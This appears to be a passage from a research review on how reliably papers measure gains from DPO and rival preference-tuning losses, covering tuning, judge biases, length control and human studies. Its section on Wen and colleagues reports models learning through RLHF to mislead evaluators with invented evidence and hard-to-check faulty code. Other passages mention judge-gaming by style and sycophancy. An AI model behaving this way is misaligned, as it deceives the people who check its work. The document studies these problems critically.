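DPO's two main settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and $\beta$, which holds the policy near its starting checkpoint. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied both on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on the Bradley–Terry model. The best version would therefore beat the worst on 84.5% of prompts. DPO's gain over the starting checkpoint was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate.

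By these figures, the worst version is about 119 points below the starting checkpoint, so the checkpoint would beat it on roughly two-thirds of prompts. A paper could report an 84.5% win rate over DPO for a "new" method that was only DPO with better settings. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because each setting had only one training run and noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of many scores.

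Settings borrowed from another experiment can perform badly when the model size or training data differs. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine settings that they had tried at every model size. On chat benchmarks, the rankings for the two smallest models correlated negatively with those for the three largest. On the average of all eleven benchmarks, the setting chosen at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst for another.

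However, retuning can take fairly little compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. The loss on held-out preference pairs takes even less compute to measure, but it was a poor guide. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave up, on average, at least half of the difference between the best and worst settings.

### Comparisons that retuned every method

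When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they warned that earlier papers might have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They searched over settings for DPO and seven other methods, and reported that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the original. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, six of the seven scored below DPO from all four starting checkpoints. The seventh, R-DPO, which adds a correction for length, beat DPO from three of the checkpoints, by at most 2.3 points. SimPO beat DPO from all four, by 3.8 to 6.4 points.

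The results on Arena-Hard were less consistent. Five of the seven rivals beat DPO when training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and one of them, CPO, also beat SimPO. Meng and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was biased toward longer answers, because CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

Their search was also slightly unequal, since the ranges they list allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If all the settings were equally good and the scores had random errors of about 1.5 points, the best of 48 would on average beat the best of 12 by about 0.9 points. That is too little to explain SimPO's leads, but DPO would be at a larger disadvantage if its best setting were not among the 12. Ahrabian and colleagues, who also tuned both methods, found a much narrower SimPO lead.

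Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same search budget in a larger comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They tested three values for each of three settings per algorithm, after consulting the methods' authors about which values to try. This took more than 3,500 training runs on two-billion-parameter Gemma models. A seven-billion-parameter Gemma model then judged each method's best model against its starting checkpoint on 200 prompts. The abstract refers to seventeen algorithms, but eighteen appear in the results, and the table includes eight of those.

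| Method | Win rate, summarisation | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (reinforcement learning, compares several answers to a prompt) | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline (an older, simpler form of reinforcement learning) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO (DPO with a squared loss) | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning (imitates the best of several answers) | 68% | 58% |
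| PPO (the traditional RLHF algorithm) | 58% | 59% |
| KTO (learns from single answers marked good or bad) | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC (raises the likelihood of preferred answers) | 48% | 52% |

With 200 prompts per win rate, a difference between two methods has a sampling error of about 9 points, so the test can't separate GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline. There is fairly good evidence that DPO beat IPO on dialogue, where the gap is 18 points, so the loss function can matter even after an equal search. Tuning didn't always improve on the starting checkpoint, which beat four of the eighteen methods on summarisation and five on dialogue.

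These scores are hard to interpret because the judge made errors. Spangher and colleagues estimated its accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, a model that was better on every prompt would score only 70%. Scores of 68% to 75% would then require models that were better on nearly every prompt, so the judge was probably more accurate on these pairs than its average suggests, or its errors favoured the tuned models. The study also didn't test SimPO, and its version of DPO collected new preferences during training instead of using a fixed dataset.

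### Twenty losses without a judge

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, scored models on GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics test problems instead of using a judge. The study includes about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the main comparison of losses, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants, using preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems.

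| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.0026 to allow for the 19 comparisons. By that standard, no variant beat DPO, and SimPO was reliably worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

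The experiment was too small to support the first part of that conclusion. Li states that five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another method varies as much, the true difference would have to be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, or about 4.6 points for the ordinary threshold. A real advantage of 3 or 4 points would usually go undetected, and ORPO's measured lead was 4.1 points.

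It is also unclear what the variation between runs represents. Li found that the training software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so runs that should have differed were identical. After Li fixed this for five of the main methods, three KTO runs scored 48.9%, 51.3% and 53.2%. But in the test of 20 losses, 12 methods ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, even though the results list different accuracies. Identical models should get identical scores, because the evaluation always takes the model's most probable next token.

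SimPO's poor result says more about its settings than about the method. Li describes the variants as using their published defaults, but the listed settings for SimPO are $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of $\gamma = 0.5$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. In SimPO's loss, the preferred answer reaches the target when

$$\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} \ge \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

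where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Li's values make the right-hand side 5, so the tokens of the preferred answer must be, on a geometric average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one. With the settings that Meng and colleagues used for their four main experiments, the required ratio is between 1.1 and 2.2. A target so far out of reach makes the loss push almost equally hard on every pair, including pairs that the model already separates well.

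Li may not have run DPO at its best setting either. Li used $\beta = 0.1$, while on their main dataset Mahadik and colleagues got their best average results at 0.01, the lowest value they tried. Li's experiment compares 20 losses at one plausible group of settings rather than at each loss's best settings.

### The same answers under two scoring rules

At seven billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first in Li's results, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But the lead is within the sampling error of about 2.7 points, and because of the seed problem it comes from what was effectively one training run per method. The lead also depends on whether the software uses strict extraction, which accepts only an answer in the expected format, or flexible extraction, which also looks for a number elsewhere in the text.

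| Model | Accuracy, strict extraction | Accuracy, flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before Li's training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The starting 3B model could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer in the expected format. DPO therefore raised its score by 5.8 points under strict extraction but lowered it by 20 points under flexible extraction. Of the five methods Li tested at 7B, DPO ranks first under flexible extraction and SimPO drops to fourth, behind IPO and KTO.

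The measurement problem thus remains even without a judge. Strict extraction marks correct answers as wrong far more often for the starting checkpoint than for the tuned model. Flexible extraction also makes mistakes, for example when a model gives the right answer and then writes another number.

A mathematics test is also a poor guide to which loss produces better chat. In the 2024 experiments by Meng and colleagues, ORPO scored 42.2% on GSM8K when training started from their own Mistral-7B checkpoint, and DPO scored 21.8%. On AlpacaEval 2 the same two models were almost level, at 14.7% and 15.1%. SimPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, at 21.5%, but was close to DPO on GSM8K. ORPO's loss includes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which may help preserve mathematical skill, although ORPO had no such advantage over DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Even within mathematics, the differences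 didn't carry over from one test to another. When Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH benchmark, their scores fell within 0.54 points of each other.

### Wins over DPO with intervals

SimPO did better in a chat experiment that used settings close to the recommended ones. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama models on human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Their proposed method, ULNM-DPO-WR, requires a larger gap between two answers when annotators had a stronger preference, adjusts for how uncertain the preferences are on each prompt, and corrects for length. They trained DPO and eight competing methods themselves and used a Skywork reward model to compare each policy with the DPO policy. The table gives win rates on 800 prompts for four methods, with 95% intervals.

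| Method compared with DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ULNM-DPO-WR | 61.5% (58.1 to 64.8) | 65.3% (62.0 to 68.6) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7 to 54.8) | 58.9% (55.6 to 62.4) |
| γ-PO | 54.6% (51.3 to 57.9) | 49.8% (46.4 to 53.2) |
| β-DPO | 24.5% (21.6 to 27.6) | 8.7% (6.8 to 10.7) |

SimPO clearly beat DPO with the larger model but not with the smaller one. The advantage didn't carry over to AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared the 8B policies with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. SimPO's length-controlled win rate there was 15.3%, against 16.4% for DPO and 21.6% for ULNM-DPO-WR. The change of judge may explain this, but the prompts and the opponent changed too.

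The intervals are more informative than a bare win rate, but they account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Khorasani and colleagues trained each policy once, so a lucky run would look like a better method. Even the choice of prompts can produce an unusual result when a table contains many comparisons. The 1B policy trained with γ-PO scored 54.6% on these 800 prompts, with an interval that excludes 50%, but only 47.3% on a separate set of 400.

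Tuning was unequal here as well. Khorasani and colleagues searched over settings for most of the rival methods on 500 other prompts, using the reward model that later judged the results. They tried eight combinations for SimPO and nine for their own family of methods, but list no search for DPO, the opponent in every comparison. Some of the leads over DPO may therefore come from DPO's settings, though that wouldn't explain why ULNM-DPO-WR did better than SimPO against it.

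β-DPO was proposed as an improvement on DPO, but at eight billion parameters it won only 8.7% of comparisons, and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. Its settings came from a search on the 1B model. A failed run, caused by settings that didn't transfer to the larger model, is a more likely explanation than a loss function that is really this much worse than DPO's.

### Gains over no tuning and gains over DPO

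Each of these experiments allows the benefit of DPO over no preference tuning to be set beside the further benefit of the strongest alternative.

| Experiment | DPO over the starting checkpoint | Strongest alternative over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, four checkpoints | +6.7 to +14.3 points | SimPO, +3.8 to +6.4 points |
| Spangher and colleagues, summarisation | 69% win rate | GRPO, about 57% (inferred from Bradley–Terry) |
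| Li, GSM8K, 1.5B, strict extraction | +18.6 points | ORPO, +4.1 points |
| Khorasani and colleagues, HelpSteer3, 8B | 59.4% win rate | ULNM-DPO-WR, 65.3% win rate |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement comes from doing any preference tuning at all. The figures in the right-hand column are also likely to be too high, because each is the best of several noisy results. The last row shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because Meta's own post-training of the starting model left DPO less to add, or because DPO's settings weren't tuned.

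The gain over no tuning is thus the more dependable of the two, provided the settings suit the model and the measure doesn't reward a fault. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a fault. They trained small models with DPO to be harmless, using DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak reward model, to label the pairs. Some of the policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting checkpoints but lost more than 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

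Oh and colleagues tested a different kind of refinement, which selects the most informative answer pairs for labelling instead of changing the loss. With the same number of labels, it did not consistently improve win rate over picking pairs at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of accuracy in Gemma-2B, so it may help models that are prone to collapse.

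A particular loss can still be the better choice for a particular model and dataset. SimPO beat a tuned DPO from four starting checkpoints in its inventors' experiments, and beat DPO again on Llama-3.1-8B two years later. It had no clear lead on the 1B model or on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1, and Li's result is weak evidence either way because it used the wrong settings. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that SimPO is worth trying, but not that it is better than DPO in general.

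## Checks against human raters and known answers

Giving every method the same tuning makes the training comparable, but a biased judge can still score the results wrongly. Adding judges helps only if their biases differ, and some policies have learned to get undeservedly high scores from several judges at once. Tests with known answers and human ratings don't depend on a language-model judge. People have biases too, including some that the judges share. Researchers have studied the preference for long answers most closely, because length is easy to measure.

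### How length control works

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because the human raters in its data also preferred longer answers. This made the score easy to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

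The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a prompt $x$, the regression predicts that the policy wins with probability

$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the policy's strength relative to the opponent, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

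For example, suppose a policy would win 40% of the time at equal length and $\phi$ is 0.8. When its answer to a prompt is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the judge would pick it 55% of the time. The correction brings the figure back to 40%.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings. Length had accounted for part of the apparent lead of a Mistral model tuned with DPO over Claude 3 Opus, which wrote answers about half as long. With length control, the Mistral model fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

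The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the score rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%.

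### A run that produced very long answers

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, through three rounds of DPO, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the training judge. By the third round, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below its raw win rate and below the 17.7% it had scored before this training.

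The 12% figure is uncertain. The paper's results table lists the same method at 45.5% with length control and 57.6% without, but not which round those scores come from. The regression is also less reliable for such a model. Few of its answers are as short as GPT-4 Turbo's, so the estimate at equal length is largely an extrapolation.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues then added a length penalty to the training loss. After three rounds, the new model gave answers as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and scored 50.5% with length control. The other measures changed much less, and not all in the same direction.

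| Measure | Starting checkpoint | After three rounds with the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 17.7% | 50.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 20.7% |
| Average of six tests with known answers | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.5% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.0% | 65.8% |

The paper's subtitle describes the result as "GPT-4 level". That is true on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard the model won only about a fifth of the time against the standard opponent, an older GPT-4. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the model's answers were no longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

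### What length control leaves uncorrected

Length control works less well for some models than for GPT-4 Turbo. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 2.1's raw score varied by 15.2 points between the concise and detailed instructions, and its length-controlled score still varied by 12.1. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a tuned Llama-3-8B, whose length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one leaves out.

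The correction also does not adjust for formatting or tone. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that language models can exploit this to rank higher on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. A reward model developed a significant formatting bias even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data.

Human voters respond to style too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena's votes for length and markdown formatting, which changed the ranking of models. Length had by far the largest effect, according to Arena, which now hosts the analysis. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later also adjusted for emoji counts and for sentiment, on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive.

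Such adjustments can remove real quality along with bias. If better answers also tend to be more positive in tone, controlling for tone will penalise good models, a problem that Arena acknowledges. Detecting a false statement that has the same length, format and tone as a true one requires a test with known answers, because no style control can distinguish the two.

### Judged gains beside factual tests

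In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks. Its 152,380 items all have known answers and cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

To test what drives a judge's verdict, researchers first had four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rate Arena-Hard answers overall and on five separate criteria. Across the models, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because each judge gave all the ratings together and may have formed an overall preference first, then matched the style rating to it.

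A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from one high-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the altered versions.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

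The changes differ in size, since a new tone affects every sentence and a factual error may affect only one. Compression may also have removed useful detail. But every answer got a prominent fact wrong, and a careful reader would probably have deducted more than 13% for that.

Feuer and colleagues measured the effect of preference tuning itself by comparing three Llama-3-8B checkpoints, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, with the same checkpoints after DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives the change in points.

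| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

All three models improved on the judged benchmark but lost some world knowledge, by small amounts that still exceed the sampling error of about 0.7 points. Changes in instruction following have an error of about 5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate gain or loss. The only large improvement outside Arena-Hard was in safety, for the Magpie model.

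Points of accuracy and points of win rate are different units, so the table can't show that the judge exaggerated the gains. A model that explained the same knowledge more clearly would produce much the same pattern, and users would benefit. The results are better evidence against a stronger claim, which Feuer and colleagues found in several papers' abstracts, that a model with a higher judged score is also more accurate or less harmful. Their evidence is limited to one preference dataset and small models. Some other loss functions, notably ORPO, did better than DPO, but none improved on the checkpoint in every respect.

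Later work confirms that judged scores and accuracy can diverge, as they did in the DPO experiments by Oh and colleagues. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews 2025 tests by Chen, Cheng and others for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users rather than tell the truth. Some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and models supported either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they were given. These tests used finished models without their starting checkpoints, so they don't show how much of the behaviour came from preference tuning.

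### When human votes support a gain

SimPO is the clearest case of human votes supporting a gain measured by a model judge. The tuned Gemma-2-9B-it rose on Chatbot Arena and, Meng and colleagues report, ranked first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The voters wrote their own prompts and didn't know which models they were comparing, so GPT-4 Turbo's preferences can't explain the result. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because SimPO didn't make answers much longer. Formatting or tone could still have contributed. The small blind comparison by Yuan and colleagues also supported the direction of their self-rewarding model's gains.

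Votes become less informative when developers train for them. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explaining that the version of Llama that Meta released was "further down" the ranking because it wasn't tuned for Chatbot Arena. A specially tuned version's high rank is weak evidence about the model that people can download.

Human raters overlook some of the same faults as language-model judges. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, compiled machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately significantly improved the language models' evaluations, but not the crowd workers'. People also have biases that a language model lacks. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown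 Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that is based on users' votes and adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

If people miss errors, training on their preferences could teach a model to make errors that are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a seven-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

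Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. To imitate people who check code with a few simple tests, they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct decisions.

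| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

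The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the second reward, readers did worse than chance after training. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, these figures imply that readers accepted wrong answers about 22 points more often and correct answers about 10 points less often. In the error model, $b$ rose and $a$ fell, as can also happen with a language-model judge.

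Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote more tests for it. But that code was harder to read, and incorrect programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. In the question task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

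It is less clear whether ordinary preference tuning has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only about the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models never saw the passage. Under this setup, the policy could learn to make its answers sound correct but not to make them more accurate.

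Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

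Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team considers the limited information part of a realistic design, because people with little time can't check a long source either. But the original paper doesn't mention the shortened passages and presents the training as standard practice. The critique covers only one of the three settings, doesn't repeat the human evaluation and leaves the programming result largely untested, although about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

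The original experiment is still good evidence that human approval can rise without any gain in accuracy when the training judge can't check the answers, but it is weak evidence that this happens in preference tuning generally. The rerun suggests that the same kind of reward can produce a large, real gain when the judge has the information it needs.

### How many human judgments a small gain needs

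Even unbiased human raters can't confirm a small gain cheaply. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple approximation. If people prefer the better model with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, a test at the usual 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments, not counting ties. Halving the lead makes the study four times as large.

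| True win rate | Human judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,600 |
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 57% | 540 |
| 60% | 260 |
| 72% | 54 |

If the calculation from its AlpacaEval 2 scores is right, the SimPO-tuned Gemma model would beat its starting checkpoint at roughly the win rate in the last row. A few dozen people could confirm a gain that large. Confirming a 55% win rate would take 53 to 175 hours at Wen and colleagues' pace of 3 to 10 minutes per judgment. Measuring a 5-point gain by comparing both models with a separate opponent would take about 2,100 judgments per model, four times as many in total as comparing them directly.

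These figures are minimums because they assume independent judgments. If the same few people rate every prompt, their shared tastes make each extra judgment less informative. Lee calculates that a correlation of only 0.001 between all the judgments would make a 55% win rate impossible to detect at any realistic sample size. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, but a study with three raters could easily have more.

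Targeting particular types of prompt helps only if the difference between the models is concentrated in a few of them. Lee proves that when the difference is spread evenly, no way of allocating the judgments does substantially better than sampling prompts in their natural proportions. A curated set can still help, because it makes preferences more consistent. For the same pairs of models, the variation between prompts was about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which is curated.

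Lee also recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the lead. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate on 50 judgments implies a full study of about 730. But a win rate from 50 judgments has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true lead could be large or absent. A pilot can identify a very large gain, but it can't reliably set the sample size for a small one. An inconclusive human study is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

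### Validating judges on close pairs

Human studies are expensive, so developers rely on judges whose rankings match Chatbot Arena's. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that this validation is too easy because the leaderboard includes models of very different quality. They recalculated the agreement using only pairs of models with similar benchmark scores. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the benchmark and the voters put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

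| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

With ties excluded, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 agrees with the voters on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of those less than 2 points apart. Xu, Gaur and colleagues take 2 points as the typical improvement in recent papers. Anand's broader audit found a median win-rate gain of 7 points, and the benchmark would be considerably more reliable for gains of that size. SimPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO falls in the range where agreement is about 76%.

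Length control improves agreement over all pairs, but the raw score does slightly better over close ones. This may be chance, since the two scores select different pairs. It may also reflect the voters' preference for longer answers, which tend to get higher raw scores.

The low figures probably understate the judges' accuracy. Lee's formula implies that separating two very similar models takes thousands of votes, so the human ranking of close pairs is noisy, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it. The leaderboard's models come from many developers, whereas a tuned model and its starting checkpoint are more alike. That similarity could make them harder to separate, or it could cancel some of the judge's biases.

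The choice of opponent matters even when people are the judges. Xu, Gaur and colleagues used 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes to rank models by their results against a single opponent. The correlation with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the opponent. Each opponent met the others only about 50 to 120 times on average, so noise explains part of the disagreement. But GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's standard opponent, produced the lowest correlation despite having more votes than any of the others, probably because it beat most models so often that their scores bunched near zero.

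## Reporting standards for trustworthy gains

Most papers will keep using model judges because human studies of small gains cost too much. Several researchers have proposed rules for using model judges, but each rule deals with particular errors, so a paper can follow one fully and still report a gain that isn't real.

### What four proposals require

Anand wants papers to specify which judges each claim covers, because the reliability of a score depends on the panel. Papers should also report the minimum detectable difference beside the gain and use the benchmark's own scoring instructions. The first two practices help readers spot claims that go beyond their evidence. Using the benchmark's instructions reduces noise but also brings in the benchmark's faults, such as the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench. Judges that follow the same wrong reference will agree with each other, so a score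 can become more reliable without becoming more accurate.

Yang and colleagues focus on records of the evaluation itself. They say papers should report the number of readable verdicts, the rule for ties and unreadable replies, and the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places. Papers should also report how padding an answer affects the judge and, for a panel, how strongly the judges' errors correlate. These records would reveal when software counts every unreadable reply as a vote for answer A. They mostly measure errors without correcting them, except that averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the average effect of position bias.

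Tu and colleagues wrote their minimum standard for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but suggest reusing it for other kinds of training. The trained and untrained models must get the same number of attempts, and papers must plot accuracy against the number of attempts. Papers must also report at least three random seeds, the share of questions each model left unanswered, and results on at least one test set that shows no sign of having been in the training data. If a language model does the scoring, it must score the same answers under several prompt templates or instruction orders, and the paper must report the spread in scores. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this stress test measures a judge's fragility but does not reduce it. A judge that prefers the tuned style under every template would also pass. The seeds seem to be for sampling answers, which would leave the variation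 between training runs unmeasured.

Xu and colleagues change how models are ranked rather than what papers disclose. Every model plays every other, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into one strength per model. This raised the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Ranking 20 models this way takes 190 matches instead of 19, so they also propose a tournament with fewer matches, modelled on the Swiss system in chess, that chooses pairings as results come in. The ranking no longer depends on a single opponent, but the judge's own preferences still affect every match.

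The table adds the controls that follow from the experiments on leakage, weak baselines and retuned rivals.

| Requirement | Error it removes or exposes | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact judge versions and the detectable difference | Claims smaller than the noise | Bias in the named judges |
| Both presentation orders | Average position bias | Preferences for length, format or tone |
| Records of ties and unreadable verdicts | False wins created by the software | Wrong verdicts in the right format |
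| Judges from several families | One judge's own tastes | Mistakes that the judges share |
| A judge unrelated to the training data | Preference leakage | Weaknesses common to most judges |
| A human-labelled sample | The judge's average bias in that match | Sampling error and the raters' own biases |
| Starting checkpoint, equally tuned rival and external model | Credit for a weak baseline | The judge's bias in all three comparisons |
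| Several training seeds | A lucky training run | Settings that suit one method better |
| Choice of checkpoint on separate prompts | Luck in picking the highest score | Selection for the judge's tastes |
| Round-robin matches | Dependence on one opponent | The judge's bias in every match |

Three judges from one company are less useful than three from different companies. When Anand repeated the main experiment with five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Using the same model through two providers adds almost nothing, since the two versions disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different models did.

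To find a judge unrelated to the training data, researchers need to trace where all of the data came from, including the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. Even an unrelated judge can be fooled, so any standard should also require researchers to read a sample of the trained model's answers, which is how Liu and colleagues found the policy that refused ordinary requests.

A paper needs all three baselines, because a gain over one of them is easily mistaken for a gain over the others.

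### Correcting a win rate with human labels

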